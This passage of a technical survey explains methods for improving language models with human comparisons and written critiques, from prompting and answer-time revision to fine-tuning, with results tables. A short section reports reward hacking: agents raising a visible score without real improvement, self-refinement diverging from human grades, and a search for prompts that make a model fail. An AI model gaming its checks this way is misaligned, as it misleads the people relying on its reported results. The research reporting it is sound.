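Critiques should help more with matters of taste than they did in the mathematics experiments. A model that can do arithmetic can find a faulty step by comparing two solutions, but it can't work out in the same way which difference between two invitation notes mattered to the user. A critique such as "leave out the excuses" identifies that difference and also applies to the next note, whereas a correction to a problem about bags of cookies applies only to that problem.

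Gao and Das's results don't test this prediction, because the model wrote their summaries. A summary can draw the model's attention to a difference, but the model may pick the wrong difference. When GPT-4 wrote the Reddit answers, adding the summary to the pair hardly changed its score from the GPT-4 judge (0.671 without it and 0.670 with it, using default answers as the worse ones). ChatGPT's score had risen by 0.042 with the same addition. To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare prompts containing actual users' choices and critiques with the same prompts without the critiques.

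A correct solution in mathematics is correct regardless of the alternative, so it works well as a demonstration. A chosen note, however, may only be the less irritating of two, and a model that copies it faithfully will also copy its faults. Bad examples could therefore be more useful here than they were in mathematics, because they could show which features of the chosen note to keep.

### Choosing among drafts

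The ICDPO method scores a model's drafts by how strongly the examples favour them, using either good examples alone or good and rejected ones. Song and colleagues tested both versions on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, none of them trained as a chatbot. The requests came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about being helpful and avoiding harm. Each prompt contained two examples, with good answers from the chatbot Llama-2-chat, and the model wrote three drafts. A separate reward model scored the results, on a scale where only differences matter:

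| Method | LLaMA | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Good examples, random draft | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| Draft chosen using good examples | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Draft chosen using good and bad examples | 28.5 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
| The same, with examples similar to the request | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the demonstrations. For Llama 2, the demonstrations added 88 points, choosing a draft added 5, and the bad examples added 1.4. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, the bad examples raised win rates by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

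The bad examples mattered more when the good ones were poor. In the 2024 version of the paper, Song and colleagues also used the dataset's original answers, which scored −11.7 on average, against 83.6 for those from Llama-2-chat. With the original answers as its good examples, Mistral scored −12.4, slightly below its score with no examples. Adding the rejected answers to the selection raised its score to −5.0. This fits the suggestion that a comparison is most useful when the chosen answer isn't a good one to copy. Picking similar examples in this setting made results worse for all three models, probably because it brought the prompt closer to the weak answers.

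The last two rows of the table suggest that prompting can match fine-tuning, but this depends on the source of the examples. When Song and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, DPO reached 95.0 with Llama 2 and 86.6 with Mistral, while the best version of ICDPO reached 63.4 and 65.9. Only the original LLaMA did better with ICDPO. Song and colleagues say the comparison may not be entirely fair. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. ICDPO searched a whole collection of examples for the two closest to each request, so it drew on far more data than two examples.

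### Turning pairs into principles

A prompt has room for only some of a user's past choices, so a developer can compress many pairs into written rules instead of picking a few. Gao and Das's summary covered a single pair. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derived rules from whole datasets and checked each rule against the data. The method works backwards from feedback to principles, whereas in constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and use it to produce feedback for training.

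Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and the verdict, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle, at random, from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and votes for the first answer, the second answer, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
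5. Software drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle that applies to 40 of them and is correct on 30 has a net score of 20. A principle that applies to only 5 is dropped as too narrow, even if it is correct on all 5. When Findeis and colleagues left out the last two steps, which test the principles, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

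To evaluate a constitution, Findeis and colleagues put it in a model's prompt and asked the model to judge new pairs of answers. On ordinary human preferences this made little difference, because the models' judgments already matched most people's. They therefore reversed every label in a sample from AlpacaEval, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They derived constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%, which shows that written principles can make a capable model choose answers it would otherwise reject. GPT-3.5-turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

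They also derived constitutions of three principles for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each constitution helped a model reproduce the choices of the user it was derived from, but not the other user's. However, the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and Findeis and colleagues tested the constitutions on the same choices they had used to derive them. The results therefore show that short lists of principles can describe differences between users, but not that they can predict a user's future choices.

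A constitution is easier to inspect and edit than a set of raw pairs. One principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly all the Chatbot Arena pairs and matched people's choices in about 57% of those. Hardly anyone would ask for overly long answers, but they may win because they contain more information. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can fit people's choices without being the reason for them. A principle that predicts choices well can therefore steer a model badly, since a model told to write overly long answers would pad them. The experiments tested how well models judge answers with a constitution, so they don't establish that the same text would improve what a model writes.

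### What a list of principles leaves open

Later researchers have tried to fix several weaknesses in the method. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) traces many poor constitutions to the first step, in which a model guesses a general principle from one pair. The later steps then keep weak guesses in place of better ones. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) combines principles drawn from people's judgments of particular answers with principles that reflect what users expect of AI in general.

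Good principles can conflict. A user may like notes that are short and warm, but warmth can take another sentence. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such conflicts matter, using six models that included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. It compared two ways of reaching a verdict from the same principles. In one, a model read the whole list and decided. In the other, each principle had one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The model's verdict matched the human choice 64.5% of the time and the majority vote matched it 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

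The models also applied individual principles differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, against 81% for a model compared with itself. A constitution that works in one model's prompt may therefore need retesting in another's. Clifford and colleagues showed a model where middling principles had succeeded and failed, then had it rewrite them. This raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but raised accuracy with the model as judge by only one percentage point.

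In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) derive the principles differently. They argue that a single explanation of a choice misses much of what went into it, especially in creative work, where people weigh several criteria at once. Their method has a set of personas, characters with different points of view, debate each comparison, and it draws the principles from their competing reasons. A language model or a decision tree then uses the principles to predict people's choices. A decision tree is a fixed series of questions, so it makes explicit how the principles combine.

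On two collections of judgments about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, the constitutions from the debates predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods or prompts that asked a model to deliberate. Language models asked to compare constitutions also preferred the ones from the debates. The prediction result is stronger evidence, because a constitution is supposed to capture what people like, and a language model may just favour fuller or better-written lists.

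## Experiments that critique and revise at answering time

A developer can also have a model critique its answer and then try again. The model's weights stay fixed, and in most of these methods the critique doesn't affect the next request. Other methods critique the prompt instead, so one critique can improve the answers to many later requests.

### Rewriting with a reward model

In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), Li, Hu and colleagues describe a method, TPO, that works on one request at a time:

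1. The model writes five answers.
2. A reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
3. The model reads both and explains why the chosen answer is better.
4. It turns that explanation into instructions for improving the answer.
5. It follows the instructions to write five new answers, which the reward model scores.
6. The best and worst of all the answers so far form the next pair, and the process repeats from step 3.

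After two rounds, the user receives the highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

The reward model only gives scores, so the critique in step 3 is the writing model's guess at the reasons for them. If the short invitation note outscores the long one, the critique may attribute the difference to the long note's apologies when its excuses lowered the score. The critique may still help the writing model use the scores, but it adds no information from a user.

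Li and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model with DPO on pairs picked by the same reward model, and they tested Meta's own chat version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard columns show win rates as decided by an AI judge, and the MATH-500 column shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

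| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Starting model with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |

TPO's large lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 almost disappears after the adjustment for length. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so much of the raw gain probably came from length. The gain in mathematics doesn't have this problem, because the answers are right or wrong.

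TPO might also win just because it has more answers to choose from. To check, Li and colleagues compared it with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N independent answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 judged TPO's result from 15 answers better than the one picked from 30 independent answers in 65.2% of cases, and better than the one picked from 60 in 57.5%. Critiquing and rewriting therefore improved the answers more than selection alone did.

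To separate the effect of the comparison from that of the critique, Li and colleagues also had the model critique and rewrite the best answer without seeing the worst one. From the second round on, reward-model scores rose less than with TPO, and models already trained on preferences gained little. Seeing the worst answer therefore helped, at least as measured by the reward model.

Li and colleagues put the computation TPO uses at about 9.3 PFLOPs per request (a PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations). Training the DPO model took about 72,840 PFLOPs. Because TPO repeats its computation on every request, its total exceeds that of DPO's one-time training after roughly 7,800 requests, not counting the computation the DPO model uses to answer. A busy chatbot receives that many requests in well under a day. TPO makes more sense for rare, valuable requests, or for preferences that change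 too often to train into a model.

### Merging several good answers

TPO contrasts the best answer with the worst, so it has no step for combining two good answers with different strengths, such as a brief draft of the invitation note and a warm one. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN; Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) adds this step. The model analyses the strengths and weaknesses of the four highest-scoring answers, then merges the answers into a new one. It critiques the merged answer and writes four revisions, and the reward model ranks everything again. The name is an analogy to the attention steps inside a transformer, since the model only reads and writes text.

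Mo and colleagues compared TSAN with TPO on a heavily compressed version of the same starting model, so the scores are much lower than those above. After five rounds, TSAN led 8.5 to 6.0 on Arena-Hard 2, a newer version of the benchmark. TPO led 32.0 to 28.2 in mathematics and 22.2 to 17.1 on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The length-adjusted win rates were nearly equal. On gpt-oss 20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, TSAN beat TPO on all seven measures. TSAN leaves out the rejected answer that had helped TPO, so contrast with a bad answer seems to be a useful but not necessary basis for a critique.

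TSAN also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was too weak for TPO. The reward model's scores rose from round to round with TSAN but fell with TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that a small model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can interpret an abstract critique. TSAN uses about a quarter more compute than TPO, at 11.78 PFLOPs per request.

Longer answers may have inflated some of TSAN's gains too. With Qwen-3-Plus, a model available only through its developer's interface, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%.

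### Keeping every critique

Feedback Descent, from Lee and colleagues, can improve any text that is easier to judge than to write, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the formula of a molecule. The model writes each new version using the best one so far and all the earlier critiques. A judge then compares the new version with the previous best, picks the better one and explains why. The software stores this critique whichever version wins, so the model can also learn from failed attempts.

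In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini wrote code for drawings of a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a city skyline. GPT-5-mini judged the drawings using five prompts, each favouring one style: ink-wash painting, minimalism, realism, retro arcade graphics or stained glass. It judged each pair twice with the order of the images swapped, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed.

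After five rounds, the drawings beat those from a plain request 100% of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and 83.3% of the time in the other. When the competing drawings came from a model that had read the judge's criteria, the loop won every time in 13 combinations, won at least 80% of the time in six more, and tied on the ink-wash skyline. So critiques of actual drawings improved the model's results more than a description of what the judge wanted. But the loop keeps a new drawing only if the judge prefers it, so high win rates with the same judge are partly automatic and don't establish that people would like the drawings better.

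The experiment with molecules is more informative, because a program calculated the scores and Lee and colleagues tested the verdicts and explanations separately. The model had to design molecules that would bind to one of six proteins and also resemble usable drugs. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No feedback (best of many independent attempts) | 8.13 |
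| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Explanations that belonged to other molecules | 7.81 |
| Verdicts with the right explanations | 9.91 |

Verdicts alone did hardly better than no feedback, while the explanations added 1.74 points. The average with full feedback about matched that of the best molecules in a database of 260,000 compounds. However, the explanations were unusually rich, with facts the model could not have worked out from a verdict, such as chemical measurements, detailed results from the binding simulation and similar compounds from databases. A remark such as "too long" adds much less to a verdict, so explanations would probably have a smaller advantage in everyday writing.

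The individual results are also noisy. For one protein, shuffling a quarter of the explanations lowered the score from 10.62 to 9.28, but shuffling half lowered it only to 10.21.

### Critiquing the prompt

A developer can run the same kind of loop on a prompt before any user sees it. The extra computing then happens once, and each later request takes only as much computing as the final prompt's length requires.

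The best-known method of this kind is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or a list of unmet requirements. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, it joins the pool.

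GEPA is more likely to rewrite prompts that have the best score on many individual tasks, because a prompt with a mediocre average may contain a good idea for some of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 62.33. Always rewriting the prompt with the highest average gave 58.33, because the search tended to get stuck on the first good idea it found.

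One of the HotpotQA prompts began as a single line asking for a search query. GEPA revised it for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, into instructions for finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Critiques of individual mathematics solutions made results worse when used as examples in a prompt, perhaps because they were so specific. GEPA has the model turn such comments into general instructions, and tests the instructions before keeping them.

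Lee and colleagues applied Feedback Descent to the same problem. Their software sorts the training tasks by which of two prompts gave a correct answer, and a model suggests what kinds of task each prompt handles better. The software checks these suggestions statistically and passes on only those the check supports. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, HoVer whether it can verify claims against several documents, and PUPA whether it can get help from another model without revealing private information.

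| Dataset | Default prompt | MIPROv2 (searches for instructions and demonstrations) | GRPO (reinforcement learning) | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 60.00 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 38.78 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 60.00 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 90.90 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and trains it to make the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. It used 24,000 attempts per dataset, while GEPA used 6,871 on HotpotQA. Lee and colleagues took the figures for every method except their own from Agrawal and colleagues.

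The table doesn't show that prompting uses feedback better than fine-tuning does, because GEPA and Feedback Descent received written feedback while GRPO received only scores. GRPO also did better than GEPA on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, by 38.00 to 32.00. All these tasks have answers or requirements that can be checked, which makes it easy to discard bad prompts. GEPA has done less well on writing and research planning, where quality is harder to check.

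Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tried Feedback Descent on a wider range of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score for story writing on LitBench rose from 4.20 to 8.25 out of 10. On WritingBench, which also covers other kinds of writing, it fell from 5.71 to 5.30. Success on a set of logic puzzles stayed below 6%. This is probably because better instructions can bring out an ability a model already has but can't make up for one it lacks.

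### Critics that miss what the writer missed

All these loops need a critique that finds real faults. If the same model writes and critiques the answer, it may miss its mistakes for the same reason it made them. Tayal and colleagues call this circularity, and point out that a model can't gain missing knowledge by rereading its answer.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if it met all of them. The models then had four chances to revise, either on their own or with a list of the requirements they had missed.

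| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

No model gained more than 2.6 percentage points by revising without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, so its main difficulty was knowing what to look for. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults it covered and struggled with the others. The feedback may have revealed parts of some answers, because the researchers built most checklists from reference solutions. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own faults.

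Models often correct an error when it appears to come from someone else but leave the same error alone in their own text, according to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts that the rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. A developer can therefore recover some corrections with little effort, but only where the model knows enough to make them.

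A more general remedy is to get the critique from a source other than the model that wrote the answer. A program can run the model's code and return the error message, or a search engine can check a fact. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may still misidentify the cause of an error when the message is accurate, and that many tasks have no such check. Several models can also criticise one another, but this helps only if they don't share the same biases. Such debates don't reliably beat simpler single-model methods.

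Developers can also train a separate critic. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for programming by rewarding critiques that lead another model to write code that passes its tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) extends the idea to tasks without such tests and rewards a critique when judges prefer the answers that result from it. In both cases the reward depends on the resulting answer, so nobody has to grade the critique itself.

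In *Critique-RL* (2025), an unchanged writer working with a trained critic solved 8.62 percentage points more mathematics problems than a writer trained by reinforcement learning. The critic could also help writers stronger than the one it had trained with. For open-ended requests, *HelpSteer3* (2025) used critiques and edits written by people to train two models, one to give feedback and one to apply it. With many drafts and critiques per request, this system scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. Such systems combine fine-tuning and prompting, since the critic is fine-tuned and its feedback then steers the writer through the writer's prompt.

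### Critiques that models don't carry out

A model may fail to act on a good critique, a problem that Jiang and colleagues call feedback friction. For the two versions of Claude 3.7 they tested, failure to use clear and accurate feedback caused between 62.8% and 100% of the errors that remained after ten attempts, depending on the dataset. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

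Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model write 25 answers in each round and removing any that had already failed. Scores rose but stayed below what full use of the feedback would have allowed. The cause is unclear. Models were no less likely to correct their answers after feedback when they were confident or when the topic was familiar, and different models failed to correct their answers on different questions.

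The models in *RefineBench* followed feedback much more successfully, probably because it was easier to follow. It named a requirement the answer had to meet, whereas Jiang and colleagues' critic had to point to a mistake in the reasoning without revealing the answer. "Leave out the excuses" also names a requirement, so friction may be less of a problem for style than for hard mathematics.

### Better scores without better answers

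Repeated revision improves whatever the judge measures, which may not be what the user wants. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model both wrote and graded essays over several rounds, while people graded the same essays by the same criteria, and the two sets of grades diverged. This is the same problem as over-optimisation in training, except that the model's weights stay fixed.

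It also occurs in programming, where the scores are objective but incomplete. In a study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had AI agents repeatedly revise programs using feedback from running them. When the goal was faster code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the runs raised the score the agent could see without improving performance on the real task.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to show how closely such a search follows its score. They used it to search for prompts that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems, without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The winning prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to the instructions on how to format the answer. The success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer.

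## Experiments that train models on comparisons and critiques

Having a model critique and revise its answers takes extra computation on every request, and a better prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks. Fine-tuning can overcome both limits. But RLHF and DPO use only the verdict from each comparison and discard any critique, so several groups have looked for ways to train on more of what people write.

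### Comparisons written out as text

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, leave a preference pair as text and fine-tune a model to continue it. With the two invitation notes, the training text could be:

> Write a note declining Priya's dinner invitation. Bad: "Dear Priya, I am so terribly sorry…" Good: "Thank you for inviting me on Saturday…"

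Software picks the wording for each pair at random from a list of templates. Some put the good answer first, and some suit a particular task, with phrases such as "a good summary is" or "you are a helpful assistant". (In three of the templates in the appendix, the good answer has the bad label. This is probably a misprint, since such examples would teach the model the opposite of what people chose.)

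The training objective is the usual one of predicting the next token, except that only the answers count:

loss = −sum of log P(token | all the text before it), over the tokens of the answers

The model therefore reads the labels but gets no practice at writing them, which Liu and colleagues say would make its own answers worse.

While predicting the second answer, the model can see the first. The two are often very similar, so the model could do well by copying the first without learning what makes one better. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hide 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens. They also train on general text so that the model keeps its other abilities.

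When the trained model gets a new request, the prompt contains only the request and the cue "Good", without any earlier answers. The model has learned in training what kind of answer follows that cue.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three collections of human comparisons. They then hired 75 people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The figures are percentages of judgments, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage.

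| Chain of Hindsight compared with | It wins | It loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers only | 44.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| The same, while making rejected answers less likely | 61.7 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning on single answers with a label | 42.3 | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 24.0 |

Training on comparisons beat fine-tuning on chosen answers, which suggests that the comparisons added something to the demonstrations they contain. It also beat training on single labelled answers, where the model sees both good and bad answers but never side by side, so seeing them together seems to help. How a method uses the rejected answers also matters, since the method that simply made them less likely was the weakest opponent in the table.

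On dialogue, Chain of Hindsight led RLHF by a similar margin, 36.9% to 23.4%, with 39.8% ties. Liu and colleagues also compared their model with Koala, a chatbot that two of them had helped build by fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Although its comparison data came from models weaker than ChatGPT, Chain of Hindsight matched Koala. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone fell well short of Koala.

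The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning, and only larger models did better. The training had small side effects. GPT-J's average score on a set of standard language tests rose from 40.6 to 41.0 after training.

These experiments provide little evidence about critiques. Liu and colleagues describe their more detailed templates as natural language feedback, but software fills them in from the ratings, so they contain hardly any information beyond the comparison. When people compared models trained on the detailed wording with models trained on plain labels, they preferred the detailed wording in 15.1% of judgments and the plain labels in 10.6%, and the other 74.3% were ties. (These figures are from the paper's table, while its text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) Liu and colleagues also didn't test the original GPT-J with marked pairs in its prompt,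 so it is unclear how much of the improvement required training.

### Critiques turned into answers to imitate

A developer can use free-form critiques by first having a model revise responses to address them. In imitation learning from language feedback, the developer then fine-tunes a model to produce the revised responses from the requests alone, so each training example is a demonstration.

In the 2022 study that introduced the method, Scheurer and colleagues wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT produced 20 refinements of each summary, and software selected one. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected refinements. On 100 new posts, judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3 before fine-tuning.

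GPT-3 achieved most of this gain without critiques or refinements, reaching 44% after fine-tuning on InstructGPT's initial summaries. In a direct comparison, judges preferred summaries from the model trained on refinements 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The critiques probably helped, but a test on 100 posts is too small to determine how much.

In a later, larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to critique 5,000 summaries of posts, naming the most important fault in each. For each post, the annotators also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one. This made it possible to test critiques, comparisons and demonstrations on the same task.

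The earlier selection method, which picked the refinement most similar to the critique, did no better than picking at random with the annotators' more varied critiques. The method makes sense if the critique describes the ideal text, but a critique such as "far too long" doesn't resemble a good short note. The researchers instead asked a model whether each refinement had followed the critique, using five wordings of the question and averaging the results. Judges preferred these selections to random ones 56% of the time. However, taking the longest refinement won 65% of the time, so judges may have been rewarding length or the extra detail that comes with it.

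The next table gives win rates over the annotators' own summaries, using 5,000 training examples for each fine-tuned model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, without further training | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on initial summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements, then choosing the best of 64 drafts | 50.8% |

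These scores are lower than in 2022 partly because the model's summaries were compared with better ones, written by annotators. Judges preferred the annotators' summaries to those by Reddit users 72% of the time. The critiques also mattered. With only 100 of them, the method did worse than the instruction-following model did without further training. The researchers suspect that their own critiques in the first study worked better because they often stated what the refinement should include.

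In the last row of the table, a reward model trained on the comparisons chose among the drafts. When it chose among drafts from the unmodified instruction-following model, the results beat those of every fine-tuned model that wrote just one draft, but this took 64 drafts per request. Combining the reward model with fine-tuning on refinements worked better than either alone, which suggests that the models learned partly different things from the critiques and the comparisons. That result came from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so the exact size of the gap is less certain.

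To find out what the critiques added, the researchers also asked for refinements without them:

| Refinement | Preferred to the initial summary | Fixes the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The critiques clearly made the model more likely to fix the fault the annotator had named. They had a smaller effect on overall preference, because the model could improve many summaries on a second attempt without a critique.

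Refinements were better training material than the annotators' summaries, even though judges liked the annotators' summaries more. This is probably because a model can more easily imitate another model's text. The fine-tuned models predicted new refinements much more accurately than new human summaries. But training on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its original behaviour than training on human summaries did, which surprised the researchers. In training on comparisons, larger shifts make undesirable behaviour more likely, but it is unknown whether the same is true of training on refinements.

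The method also needs a model that can follow a critique when revising text. When told to remove certain offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and smaller versions less than 10% of the time. This limited the method to very large models in 2023, but much smaller ones can now revise text well.

### Models that draft, critique and refine

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) kept the critique in the training text. Annotators read answers to 1,000 requests. People had written about a quarter of the answers, and fairly weak models had written the rest. The annotators scored each answer, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and wrote a refinement. The instructions ruled out vague remarks such as "the overall quality is high" and required the refinement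 to address every point in the critique and change nothing else.

From these records, Jin and colleagues built three kinds of training text:

- the request and the refinement
- the request, the first answer and the refinement
- the request, the first answer, the critique and the refinement

The shortest version is a demonstration. Adding the first answer makes it resemble a preference pair, with the worse answer always first, and the longest version adds the critique. A model trained on one of the longer versions writes the extra parts itself before giving its final answer. People and GPT-4 compared the final answers to 486 requests:

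| Comparison | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the first answer, against the refinement alone | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Adding the first answer and critique, against the refinement alone | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Adding the critique, against the first answer and refinement | 54.0% | 56.9% |

The first answers made more difference than the critiques. But part of that effect may come from the extra computation and second try a model gets by writing a draft before its final answer, rather than from learning from comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that drafting and critiquing lead to better final answers, but not whether first attempts improved.

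A model trained to critique and refine answers can also refine those of other models. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, and had it refine answers from ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred the refined answers to ChatGPT's originals 56.6% of the time after one round and 65.9% after five. Human judges preferred the first-round answers 58.2% of the time. The refined answers were often worse on programming and mathematics, which the training records didn't cover.

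The method needs little data, as gains levelled off at around 800 records. Larger models made better use of the records. After training on 800 records, a 6-billion-parameter model's refinements beat the original answers 65.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a 40-billion-parameter model.

In separate tests, the fine-tuned Falcon scored 4.9 out of 5 for following detailed critiques but only 3.2 for writing its own. ChatGPT, which graded the tests, gave itself 5.0 and 3.7. Both models were worse at finding faults than at fixing them, as were the models in *RefineBench*.

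### Better first attempts through critiques

Most users want a good answer the first time, without having to criticise a draft. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song and colleagues study how a model can learn from critiques that are available only during training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model attempts a task. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, writes a critique of up to 200 words, and Llama tries again. Either a program or a language model checks each attempt and gives it a reward between 0 and 1.

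The obvious approach is to train for the highest total reward:

total = expected reward of the first attempt + expected reward of the second attempt

Song and colleagues did this with GRPO, which makes attempts that beat their group's average more likely. One of their tasks was Knights and Knaves, a type of puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. This training raised the share of puzzles the model solved on its first attempt from 5.8% to 35.2%, and the model solved 63.6% on its second attempt. The critiques added nothing to the first attempt, since ordinary GRPO with a single attempt and no critiques reached 37.3%.

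Rewarding the second attempt mainly teaches the model what to write when its prompt contains a critique. To improve the first attempt, training has to connect the original request to the critique or to the answer that follows it. Song and colleagues test two ways of doing this, each added to the training on total reward.

#### Learning from the second attempt

In self-distillation, the model learns to give its second answer straight away, in response to the original request. This is close to context distillation, with the first attempt and the critique as the text that the model learns to do without. But some second answers are wrong, so each one has a weight:

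weight = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

A positive weight makes the answer more likely as a first attempt, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

GRPO would normally subtract the average score of the second answers instead. Suppose 2 of 8 first answers are right, and all 8 second answers are right after the critiques. The second answers' average is 1, so every weight would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from eight correct solutions. The first answers' average is 0.25, which gives each solution a weight of 0.75. The problem would be common, because if critiques make second answers 95% reliable, all eight are right about two-thirds of the time. Subtracting the first answers' average lets the model keep learning until its first answers no longer need to improve.

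There is a further complication, because the model wrote its second answers with a critique in the prompt. They aren't typical of what it would write without one. In theory, training can correct for this by multiplying each weight by

P(answer | request) / P(answer | request, first attempt and critique)

With this correction, training would on average follow the right direction for first attempts. But the ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so even small differences build up. On AIME problems, the two probabilities differed by a factor whose logarithm averaged 142, which corresponds to a 62-digit number. A few extreme answers would therefore dominate training. Song and colleagues tried limiting the ratio, but training was still unstable, so they left the correction out and accepted some bias.

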